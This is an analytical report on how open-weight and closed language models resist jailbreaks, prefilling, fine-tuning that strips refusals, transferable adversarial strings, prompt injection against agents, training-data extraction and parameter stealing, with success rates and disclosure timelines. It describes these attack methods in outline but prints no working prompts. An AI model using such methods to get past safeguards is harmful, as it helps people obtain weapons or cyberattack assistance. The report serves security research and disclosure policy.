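With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, it solved only 10.0% with the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

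For this attack, the safeguards around the model accounted for nearly all of the difference. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, anyone could run the model without those safeguards. But the result covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI had found and could design its defences against, and AISI found others.

The filters also miss some high-risk material. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of such material in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. The lower rate for cybersecurity may help explain why AISI's universal jailbreaks were for cyberattacks, although OpenAI doesn't make this connection.

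A company's published results may or may not include these filters. OpenAI's main jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 tests the model without its full safeguards, and OpenAI says that its production system is much harder to break. Comparing the evaluation's results with a downloaded model's would be a reasonable way to compare refusal training. FAR.AI's leaderboard, by contrast, measures the whole system that customers use.

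### What an attack success rate leaves out

If a jailbreak works on 8% of attempts, which is within CAISI's range for the American models, someone who tries ten times has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. They are not, since a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others every time. But a low success rate still offers less protection against a persistent attacker than it seems to, unless the company notices the repeated attempts.

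Testers also choose different attacks, which can favour either open or closed models. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of popular ones. A test that copies public prompts partly measures how recently each developer updated its defences.

*Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's later study of 15 models, recommends that developers publish attack success rates under two test conditions and break them down by type of attack, since a single average can hide a serious weakness. It also suggests that people review any model whose success rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between the two conditions.

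The number of jailbreaks is also not the same as the number of flaws. Grok 4.5's 448 universal jailbreaks are combinations of the same 67 techniques, and many are similar to each other. One improvement to the model's safeguards might stop hundreds of them. Timm and colleagues allow for this when they estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, but their headline totals count every combination.

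Some models are also tested more than others. Four private groups spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6 before its release, in addition to AISI's work and OpenAI's own. A less prominent open-weight model may get a few days of testing from one team, so its known flaws may be a smaller share of all the flaws it has.

Hours of expert effort are a better guide, but they depend on the experts' methods. Davies says AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods as defences have improved. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take the same team less time now.

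Finally, success rates are a poor measure of how much harm an answer could do. FAR.AI checked whether responses were specific and relevant, but didn't directly check whether they were accurate. A jailbroken model that is worse at chemistry is less dangerous, even if it answers every request. This used to favour open-weight models more, because they have generally been less capable than the best closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about as good at cyberattack tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

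### Differences between developers

AISI's expert times make it possible to compare the gap between open and closed models with other gaps. The figures in the table come from Davies and AISI. Every row except the last compares only two tests, so those figures are examples rather than averages.

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biology | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours | about 40 times |
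| Requests to the same model: other harmful topics or biology | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 times |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 times |
| Open-weight or closed | not given | not given | 15 times |

The gap between open and closed models is large, but so are other gaps between models. It is slightly larger than the gap between two developers in AISI's example and much smaller than the one in FAR.AI's test, where the cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among closed models alone. CAISI's results suggest that open-weight models also vary widely, with DeepSeek's models at 95% or more and gpt-oss apparently at 12% or less. Because these tests use different measures, there is no sound way to calculate how much of the total variation is due to openness.

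More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked a range of models. Capability, as measured by a science benchmark, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted. AISI thinks resistance depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its defences, and on which models and topics it chooses to protect.

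That explanation fits most of the evidence here. Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more than a year improving their layered safeguards, and their models did best in FAR.AI's test. Grok 4.5 is just as closed, but its safeguards failed against hundreds of combinations of known tricks.

The practical implications depend on who is choosing the model. A company building a customer service assistant needs to know how well its own model resists attack, and the best closed models seem strongest. Someone looking for help with a weapon can try several models and will care most about which is easiest to break.

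## What does having the weights add for attackers and defenders?

In most of the tests above, testers only sent text to a model and judged its replies. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also examine its calculations and change them. This helps attackers, but also researchers and defenders.

### What a download allows

Someone with a model's weights can work backwards through its calculations to measure how a small change to the input would affect the chance of a particular reply. This measurement, called a gradient, can guide a search for jailbreaks. A customer who sees only the replies has to search by trial and error.

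People who run a model themselves can also write the beginning of its reply, which is called prefilling. A language model produces text one piece at a time, each based on the text before it. Refusal training makes the model likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. If someone has already written an opening that complies, the model often continues from there instead.

A more drastic option is to fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or to edit the weights directly to the same effect.

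Attackers can do all of this unobserved because, as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally. An attacker with a copy can make as many attempts as their computing budget allows.

Some developers of closed models offer part of this access too. Several companies' APIs allow prefilling, and some companies sell fine-tuning. But the developer can choose whether to offer these features, and can withdraw them if people misuse them.

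### How well prefilling works

The largest study of prefilling is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), also produced at FAR.AI. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 openings, five for each of 23 strategies. They counted an answer as successful only if two automated judges both rated it seriously harmful.

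The best single strategy worked on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. An attacker who tried all 115 openings could get nearly all the models to give a harmful answer to almost every request. Even Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent models, gave harmful answers to 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

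These numbers are only partly due to prefilling. When the researchers sent each request 115 times without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once for 83% of requests. Prefilling made a much bigger difference for models such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which refused most requests without it.

A successful attack can also make a model less capable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b normally reasons about a request before answering it, and openings inserted into that reasoning worked on only 25% of requests. Openings that bypassed the reasoning worked on at least 99%, but nearly all of these strategies lowered the model's score on a maths test, which was 96.2% without an attack, by 10 to 54 percentage points. An attacker who needed help with a hard technical problem might therefore get much worse answers. However, an opening written specifically for gpt-oss worked on 92.2% of requests and lowered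 the maths score by only 4.8 points.

Struppek and colleagues tested no closed models, so their study doesn't measure a gap between open and closed ones. Most of their requests were for general information rather than specialised technical help, and they didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Fine-tuning the safeguards away

Prefilling leaves the model unchanged. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested what happens when attackers modify the model. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, to 21 open-weight models. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, because a badly chosen setting can make a model look safer than it is.

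The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Tampering can also damage a model's abilities. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers would have been of little use. They therefore counted only settings that lowered a model's score on that test by no more than a tenth.

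Under that limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 for at least one attack. The score measures how harmful the answers were, not how often attacks worked. Simple methods did almost as well as elaborate ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the most effective method. Even fine-tuning on harmless material made the models somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests, so a company could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it.

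The 21 models have at most about 8 billion parameters each, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, although University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes them as leading models. Hossain and colleagues also tried a few attacks on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which reached 0.86 and 0.93. These preliminary tests gave no sign that size protects a model.

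Developers could try to train a model so that its safeguards survive tampering. Five of the 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened this way, and four of them did little better than the original in the worst case. The exception, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. According to Casper and colleagues, even a model that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars.

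Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this approach.

Few developers publish tests of how well their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

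### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Customers who fine-tune a closed model never get its weights, but *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that they could remove the safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning at the time. As few as ten harmful examples could eliminate almost all refusals.

The companies screen the training examples that customers upload. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that OpenAI rejected an entire job if its filters flagged a single example, and that these filters caught the researchers' early attempts to disguise harmful examples. In *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), OpenAI's service blocked openly harmful training data, but a less obvious attack got through. It cost about $85, and afterward GPT-4o complied with 57% of harmful requests. OpenAI paid the researchers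 a bug bounty for reporting it.

A filter that screens fine-tuning examples one at a time can approve every one of them, even though together they teach the model something harmful. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) demonstrates this on OpenAI's models.

Fine-tuning services can also reveal information that helps with other attacks. They usually tell customers how closely the model's outputs match the training examples, which honest developers need to know. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers used this feedback from Google's Gemini service to develop prompt injections. The researchers did not have the weights, but the feedback gave their search some of the guidance that a gradient would have.

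A customer who removes a closed model's safeguards in this way still can't share the altered model as a file. The company can also filter the model's answers and improve its own checks after someone reports the problem.

### Do attacks on open models work on closed ones?

An attacker could develop an attack on a downloaded model and then try it on a closed one. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that this could work very well. They used gradients from two small open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to find strings of mostly meaningless text that made the models comply with harmful requests. They then added these strings to 388 requests and sent them to closed models.

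| Closed model | Success with the request alone | Success with at least one of the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column counts a request as a success if any of several strings worked on it, which favors the attacker. On GPT-4, the best single string worked on 34.5% of requests. PaLM 2's figure is higher partly because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt instead of one.

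The large differences in success rates between models suggest that the attack depended on some similarity between the practice model and the target. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues thought this might explain the high success rates on OpenAI's models.

Later attacks of the same kind usually transferred less well to other models. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* found as early as October 2023 that strings developed on Vicuna worked much less often on other models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved the method and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini remained low.

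In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether gradients help with prompt injection against AI agents that handled email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace messages. They developed injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and selected cases in which the injections worked. These injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%.

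Gradients didn't seem to help much even against Qwen3-4B itself. In a smaller comparison, a search guided by gradients succeeded about 25% of the time, while one that picked its changes at random succeeded about 33% of the time. Another method, which had a second AI model write and revise the injections using only the target's replies, succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for the gradient search. It also succeeded about 5% of the time when aimed directly at GPT-5, more often than the injections carried over from Qwen.

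This supports the earlier suggestion that λ, the factor by which secrecy slows an attacker, may be close to 1 for some attacks. Gradients may still be more useful for altering images than text, because pixels can be changed in much smaller steps than words. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that altered images designed to work across models succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. These attacks made the models misread pictures, so the rates aren't comparable with jailbreak rates.

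Readable jailbreaks can transfer between models much better than meaningless strings. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to develop conversations that got harmful answers from open-weight models. The researchers then sent the 40 most successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, to five closed models. The attacks produced nearly complete harmful answers 90% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

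Google's Gemini 3 Flash did no better than GPT-5, which suggests that the 70% isn't just due to OpenAI having made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5. The search needed only gpt-oss-120b's replies, not its weights, but having a copy let the researchers make thousands of attempts without a company blocking them.

Results for GPT-5 alone therefore range from almost nothing to 70%. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that its method carried over to GPT-5 18.67% of the time, while most of the earlier attacks it tested never did. The type of attack matters, and so does the practice model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that 72% of attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but only 24% of those developed on the smaller model worked on the larger one. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025)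 similarly found that attacks carried over more easily from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker training than the reverse.

*SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge" (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is a broader comparison of 13 jailbreak methods. The average share of attacks that worked on a new model varied widely by method, from 3.7% to 43.4%. All three target models were open-weight, and one of the four models used to develop the attacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was closed. The figures therefore don't measure how well closed models resist attacks developed on open ones.

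Attacks from three of the methods worked better on average against the new targets than against the models the researchers had developed them on. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the new target has weaker safety training. A jailbreak that fails on a well-defended closed model could therefore still work against an open one.

### Shared flaws can come to light earlier

Different developers' models may have the same weaknesses because they learn similar things from similar text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) gives a related explanation, that jailbreaks carry over between models with similar internal representations. Its experiments used open-weight models, and comparing internal representations directly requires access to the weights.

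If a closed model shares a flaw with an open one, outsiders can find it in the open model without the closed model's developer knowing or agreeing, possibly before the closed model is released. This could shorten the time the flaw stays hidden, but it also gives attackers a chance to find it first.

Even a fairly low transfer rate can help an attacker avoid detection. Suppose someone develops many jailbreaks on their own computer, then tries them one by one on a closed model. If each attempt has the same independent chance of working, they will need between one and two attempts on average at a 70% transfer rate, about six at Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 17.5%, and fifty at 2%. The company has a record only of these attempts, not of the earlier work on the attacker's computer, and six requests are much harder to notice than thousands.

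Researchers can use the same approach to warn companies. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave their full set of attacks only to the affected companies.

However, researchers can't learn everything about a closed model by studying an open one, which lacks the closed model's filters, account checks and any flaws specific to its training. Tricks that work on one closed model may fail on another, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed, so someone still has to test each system.

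### What defenders can do with the weights

Open weights let people investigate a model without asking its developer for access. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. They could look for the internal causes of its behaviour, while outsiders studying a closed model of similar ability could usually see only its answers.

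Having the weights also makes experiments easier to repeat. Anyone with the same copy of Vicuna can rerun Zou and colleagues' search on it. Repeating their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 requires OpenAI to keep the 2023 versions they used available. Otherwise, a failed repeat could mean either that the original result was wrong or that OpenAI fixed the flaw.

Repeated testing has already corrected some overly optimistic claims. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Hossain and colleagues note that papers proposing defences against tampering often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Attacks by other researchers suggest that the best defences withstand only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues also tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM, against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They could find out how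 much of its ability a model hardened with TAR had lost because TAR's designers had published one.

Having the weights also lets outsiders build defences without waiting for the developer. Xu and colleagues tested a defence that reads a model's internal calculations and blocks requests that look like jailbreaks. On Llama 3 and Mistral models, it reduced the success of 11 of the 13 attack methods by at least 96%, but of the other two by only 20% to 49%. Customers of a closed model couldn't add this defence themselves, because an API doesn't normally show them the internal calculations.

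These repairs protect a model only if whoever runs it chooses to use them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can add the defence, turn off prefilling and stop staff from changing the weights, but someone who downloads the same model at home can leave out all three protections.

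## How long do flaws in closed models stay out of public view?

Researchers have published enough dates to estimate how long a handful of flaws in closed models stayed out of public view. Most became public between two months and a year after someone first found them, and the finders had agreed to or chosen much of that delay. The dates for open-weight models are less complete, so it is hard to say whether their flaws become public any faster.

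### Training data from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, a researcher working on an unrelated paper noticed that when a prompt involved repeating a word, ChatGPT sometimes dropped its usual conversational style and produced what looked like random web text. By 31 July, the researcher's team had compared some of this text with a public dataset and found long exact matches, which showed that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data.

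In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used this trick to recover more than 10,000 passages from gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, for about $200. They estimated that an attacker who spent more could recover over ten times as many. Some passages contained personal information, including a real email address and phone number.

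Standard tests would have missed the problem. Under earlier attacks, ChatGPT seemed 50 times more private than any previous model. Its training as a chat assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it, and the new attack drew it out 150 times more often. The team's web post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, estimates that people had already used ChatGPT for more than a billion hours and, as far as the researchers could tell, no one had noticed the problem.

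The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the 90 days customary in software security, and published on 28 November. The disclosure lag was therefore 140 days, with 50 before OpenAI heard about the flaw and 90 of agreed delay.

But other people had already seen parts of it. Nasr and colleagues mention that several independent researchers found the same trick in early August, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter, without realising that the output was training data. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recall in *Bye Bye Bye* that the file-storage company Dropbox found a related effect in April 2023, in which repeated characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions, and published it that summer. The lag could be anything from a few weeks to seven months, depending on whether we count from Dropbox's discovery or Nasr's, and whether we stop when the trick became public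 or when someone explained what it did.

The date of the fix is also unclear. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI was blocking prompts that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word). 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when the site's reporters tried the attack. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that its writer could still reproduce the attack through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sold access to the model. So when more than one company runs a closed model, its users may not all get a fix on the same day.

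The researchers warned that a filter for repeated words would stop their attack without fixing the flaw, since the model would still have memorised the text. Six weeks after they published, Dropbox found that repeating certain longer sequences got past OpenAI's filter, and extracted training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dropbox reported this on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI was blocking the longer sequences by 29 January. Dropbox's Breitenbach and Wood published the finding on 19 March, 71 days after the company's first recorded example. This could count as a new flaw in the filter or as the old flaw in the model. If it counts as the old flaw, the fix for that flaw came much later than the first filter.

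### Part of a model's parameters

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API requests to recover parts of OpenAI and Google models that closed-model developers try to keep secret.

It relied on the last step of a language model's calculation. The model produces a list of h numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

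scores = W · (list of h numbers)

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the scores for every prompt are a mixture of the same h patterns, where h, the model's width, is only a few thousand. Someone who collects more than h lists of scores can find h by counting the independent patterns, then work out W, apart from an unknown linear transformation. OpenAI's and Google's APIs didn't show customers the full scores, but two optional features together revealed enough to reconstruct them.

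| OpenAI model | Cost of finding its width | Cost of recovering its last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests and confirmed that the widths were correct. To protect the weights of the two newer models, the researchers didn't extract their last layers. They also deleted the data they had obtained. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, which is a small part of a model, and no immediate practical harm from someone extracting that layer.

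In an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team says it had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised the attack would work on commercial APIs. The researchers notified the affected companies in December and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. Google then changed its API, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. The flaw stayed out of public view for about five months if its discovery dates from October 2023, or more than three years if it dates from 2020.

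At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues left the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models out of their paper. That same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their method cost less than $1,000. A vendor that negotiates a delay with one team can't bind a team it has never heard from, and it can't know whether someone who wouldn't report the flaw found it first.

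### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Researchers found memorised text again in 2025, this time nearly entire books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four closed models on eleven copyrighted books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once jailbroken, reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. These were among the best results, and most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

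The researchers found in August 2025 that their method worked, and they told the four companies on 9 September. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day window ended on 9 December, and the researchers published in January 2026.

Cooper and others had already extracted whole books from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Ahmed and colleagues used those results to choose which books to try, and mostly picked ones that Llama had memorised well. This fits the earlier suggestion that the public may learn about a closed model's flaws sooner if an open model has the same flaws. But this Llama model had not been trained as an assistant, so its output contradicted fewer promises about the model's behaviour than Claude's did.

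*From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a universal jailbreak that took much longer to reach the public. Its author, who was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was working on a tool that generated examples of AI agents misbehaving. On 9 September 2025 the author wondered whether someone could misuse the tool's prompt, and within about three hours had turned it into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. Within three days it had worked on three of the four leading models tested.

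The author began contacting developers that month. The post discusses FAR.AI's leaderboard tests of July 2026 and was public by 3 September, so it appeared ten to twelve months after the discovery. Even then, the author left out the prompt. In the meantime, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaking new models, had independently published a jailbreak of GPT-5.2 that used similar techniques.

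In this case, open weights didn't shorten the lag. The jailbreak worked on nearly every request to Llama 4 Maverick and several DeepSeek models, models that anyone could have tested at home. But the author kept the jailbreak private for all the models, so the public learned of the flaw in the open and closed ones on the same day.

AISI also used coordinated disclosure for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with only one full success. AISI's announcement doesn't give the dates when it found the attack or told the companies.

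Other findings came out quickly. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, submitted a report on Claude Fable 5 a week after its release. Franco used automated attacks to try 7,826 harmful requests on that model and on Claude Opus 4.8, and a panel of three AI judges checked the apparent successes. Franco concluded that both models were "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because an attacker can succeed on many requests without one prompt that works on most of them.

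Pliny said in July 2026 that he was withholding a universal jailbreak. What happened next is unclear, including whether he reported it to the vendor and whether anyone fixed it. If it is still secret, its disclosure lag is still growing.

### The dates side by side

The table includes three open-weight cases: the strings that Zou and colleagues developed on Vicuna, the training data that Nasr and colleagues extracted from open models, and the Llama books. If nobody has published the date a flaw was discovered, the time between the model's release and the flaw's disclosure sometimes gives an upper limit on the delay.

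| Flaw | Model released | First known discovery | Vendor told | Fixed | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: training data | March 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | partly, by late November 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 140 days |
| OpenAI and Google: last layer | 2020 to 2023 | October 2023 (idea in 2020) | December 2023 | partly, by 3 March 2024 | March 2024 | about 5 months |
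| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: gap in the repetition filter | March 2023 | 8 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 | by 29 January 2024 | 19 March 2024 | 71 days |
| Four closed models: books | February to April 2025 | August 2025 | 9 September 2025 | not on all by 9 December 2025 | January 2026 | about 5 months |
| Closed and open-weight models: the MATS jailbreak | 2025 and 2026 | 9 September 2025 | from September 2025 | by some vendors, dates unknown | July to September 2026 | 10 to 12 months |
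| Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers: AISI's attack | August 2025 (GPT-5) | unknown | unknown | unknown | February 2026 | unknown |
| Claude Fable 5: automated jailbreaks | 9 June 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | June 2026 | about a week or less |
| Pliny's withheld jailbreak | unknown | by July 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Open-weight, Vicuna: jailbreak strings | March 2023 | unknown | unknown | unknown | July 2023 | 4 months or less |
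| Open-weight, Pythia, LLaMA and others: training data | 2021 to 2023 | unknown | before publication | unknown | 28 November 2023 | unknown |
| Open-weight, Llama 3.1 70B: books | July 2024 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 2025 | 17 months or less |

Six of the rows that involve closed models have a lag or an upper limit on it, and the median is a little under five months. The values range from a week to nearly a year, and with so few cases, that range is more informative than the median.

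These figures depend heavily on how long researchers customarily wait before publishing. Of the 140 days for ChatGPT's training data, 90 were the standard waiting period, which the researchers who extracted the last layer and those who extracted the books also observed. Within five days, OpenAI had blocked the flaw that Dropbox found, but the public heard about it seven weeks after that. If researchers customarily waited 30 days, most of the lags would be about two months shorter, but the models would be just as vulnerable and the flaws just as hard to find.

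None of the purely open-weight cases has a discovery date. One likely reason is that researchers mostly publish timelines to show that they gave a vendor time to fix a flaw. An open-weight developer can't repair downloaded copies, so researchers have less reason to agree on a delay or record when it began. Nasr and colleagues still sent drafts to the creators of the open models they had attacked, but they give a discovery date only for ChatGPT.

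Measuring from the model's release avoids this problem. The Vicuna strings were public four months after the model came out, compared with nine months for ChatGPT's training data and nine to eleven months for the books. The shorter time for Vicuna may not reflect an advantage for open models, because these figures come from different attacks by different teams, and the Fable 5 report took only a week.

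### How long jailbreak prompts keep working

People post many jailbreaks online as soon as they find them, so there is almost no disclosure lag. For these, a more useful measure is how long the prompt keeps working after it becomes public.

The first large study was Shen and colleagues' *Do Anything Now* (2023), named after a popular prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, including online forums and chat groups. Some of these prompts worked on 95% of forbidden requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI had added a safeguard against such prompts, but people could get around it by rewording them. So at least some flaws in closed models were still unfixed eight months after they became public.

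Shen and colleagues also found 803 accounts that had created or shared the prompts. Of these, 28 had each been refining prompts for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts per account.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which prompts were in use on each day of 2023. It assumed that novices pick the prompts with the most votes and that experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. This gives a plausible picture of how the popularity of prompts changed, but a prompt can stay popular after it stops working or lose popularity while it still works.

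By 2025 most circulating jailbreak prompts seemed to be failing. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked appeared first on Discord, a chat platform. The Discord jailbreaks succeeded only 3.9% of the time against Claude models and 1.6% against OpenAI's. *PrompTrend* also warns that defenders who watch only formal collections will see attacks only after people on platforms like Discord have improved them.

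*JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally worked less well on newer models. Smaller models sometimes looked safer too, but only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions in the jailbreak prompts and gave useless answers.

A jailbreak can also stop working without anyone having fixed the flaw it exploits. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on a group of related models. Only 4.7% worked at least 90% of the time on every model. If models with the same training differ this much, retraining a model could by chance break some old jailbreaks and make others work. A jailbreak's failure is therefore weak evidence that the vendor has fixed the underlying flaw.

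The MATS jailbreak shows how differently the same prompt can fare from one developer to another. The author sent 179 harmful requests to 23 models and counted only answers that an AI judge gave a perfect score for harmfulness. These are some of the results with the models' reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed): 100% | Claude Sonnet 5 (closed): 0% |
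| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed): 95.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed): 34.1% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight): 99.4% | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed): 0.6% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight): 99.4% | Kimi K3 (open-weight): 20.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (open-weight): 98.3% | V4 Pro (open-weight): 99.4% |

Four of the five developers improved, and the only one that did not improve publishes its models' weights. Kimi K3 is also open-weight, but it resisted the jailbreak better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and it refused every request when reasoning was turned on.

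Other researchers had already documented every technique in the jailbreak, some of them years earlier, and the author had only combined them. Individual prompts may keep working for months, but the tricks behind them seem to last much longer. It is debatable whether a new combination of old tricks is a new flaw. If it isn't, its lag should be counted from the discovery of the oldest trick, and most of the flaw was public from the beginning.

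### Quick claims and slow details

People often announce a jailbreak within hours or days of a model's release, but months pass before anyone publishes details that others can check. The lag depends on whether the announcement or the detailed account counts as publication.

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny posted examples and claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Some claims like this might not describe real flaws, and outsiders would have trouble finding out which. A table that counted them all would show flaws in closed models becoming public almost immediately, even if some entries weren't flaws.

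The public can also learn very little from a true claim. When Pliny said that he was withholding a universal jailbreak, people learned that one might exist, but not how it worked or how much harm it could do. The MATS author published success rates for 23 models but withheld the prompt, so customers can compare the models but other researchers can't repeat the test. Carlini and colleagues disclosed more, publishing their full method and withholding one number.

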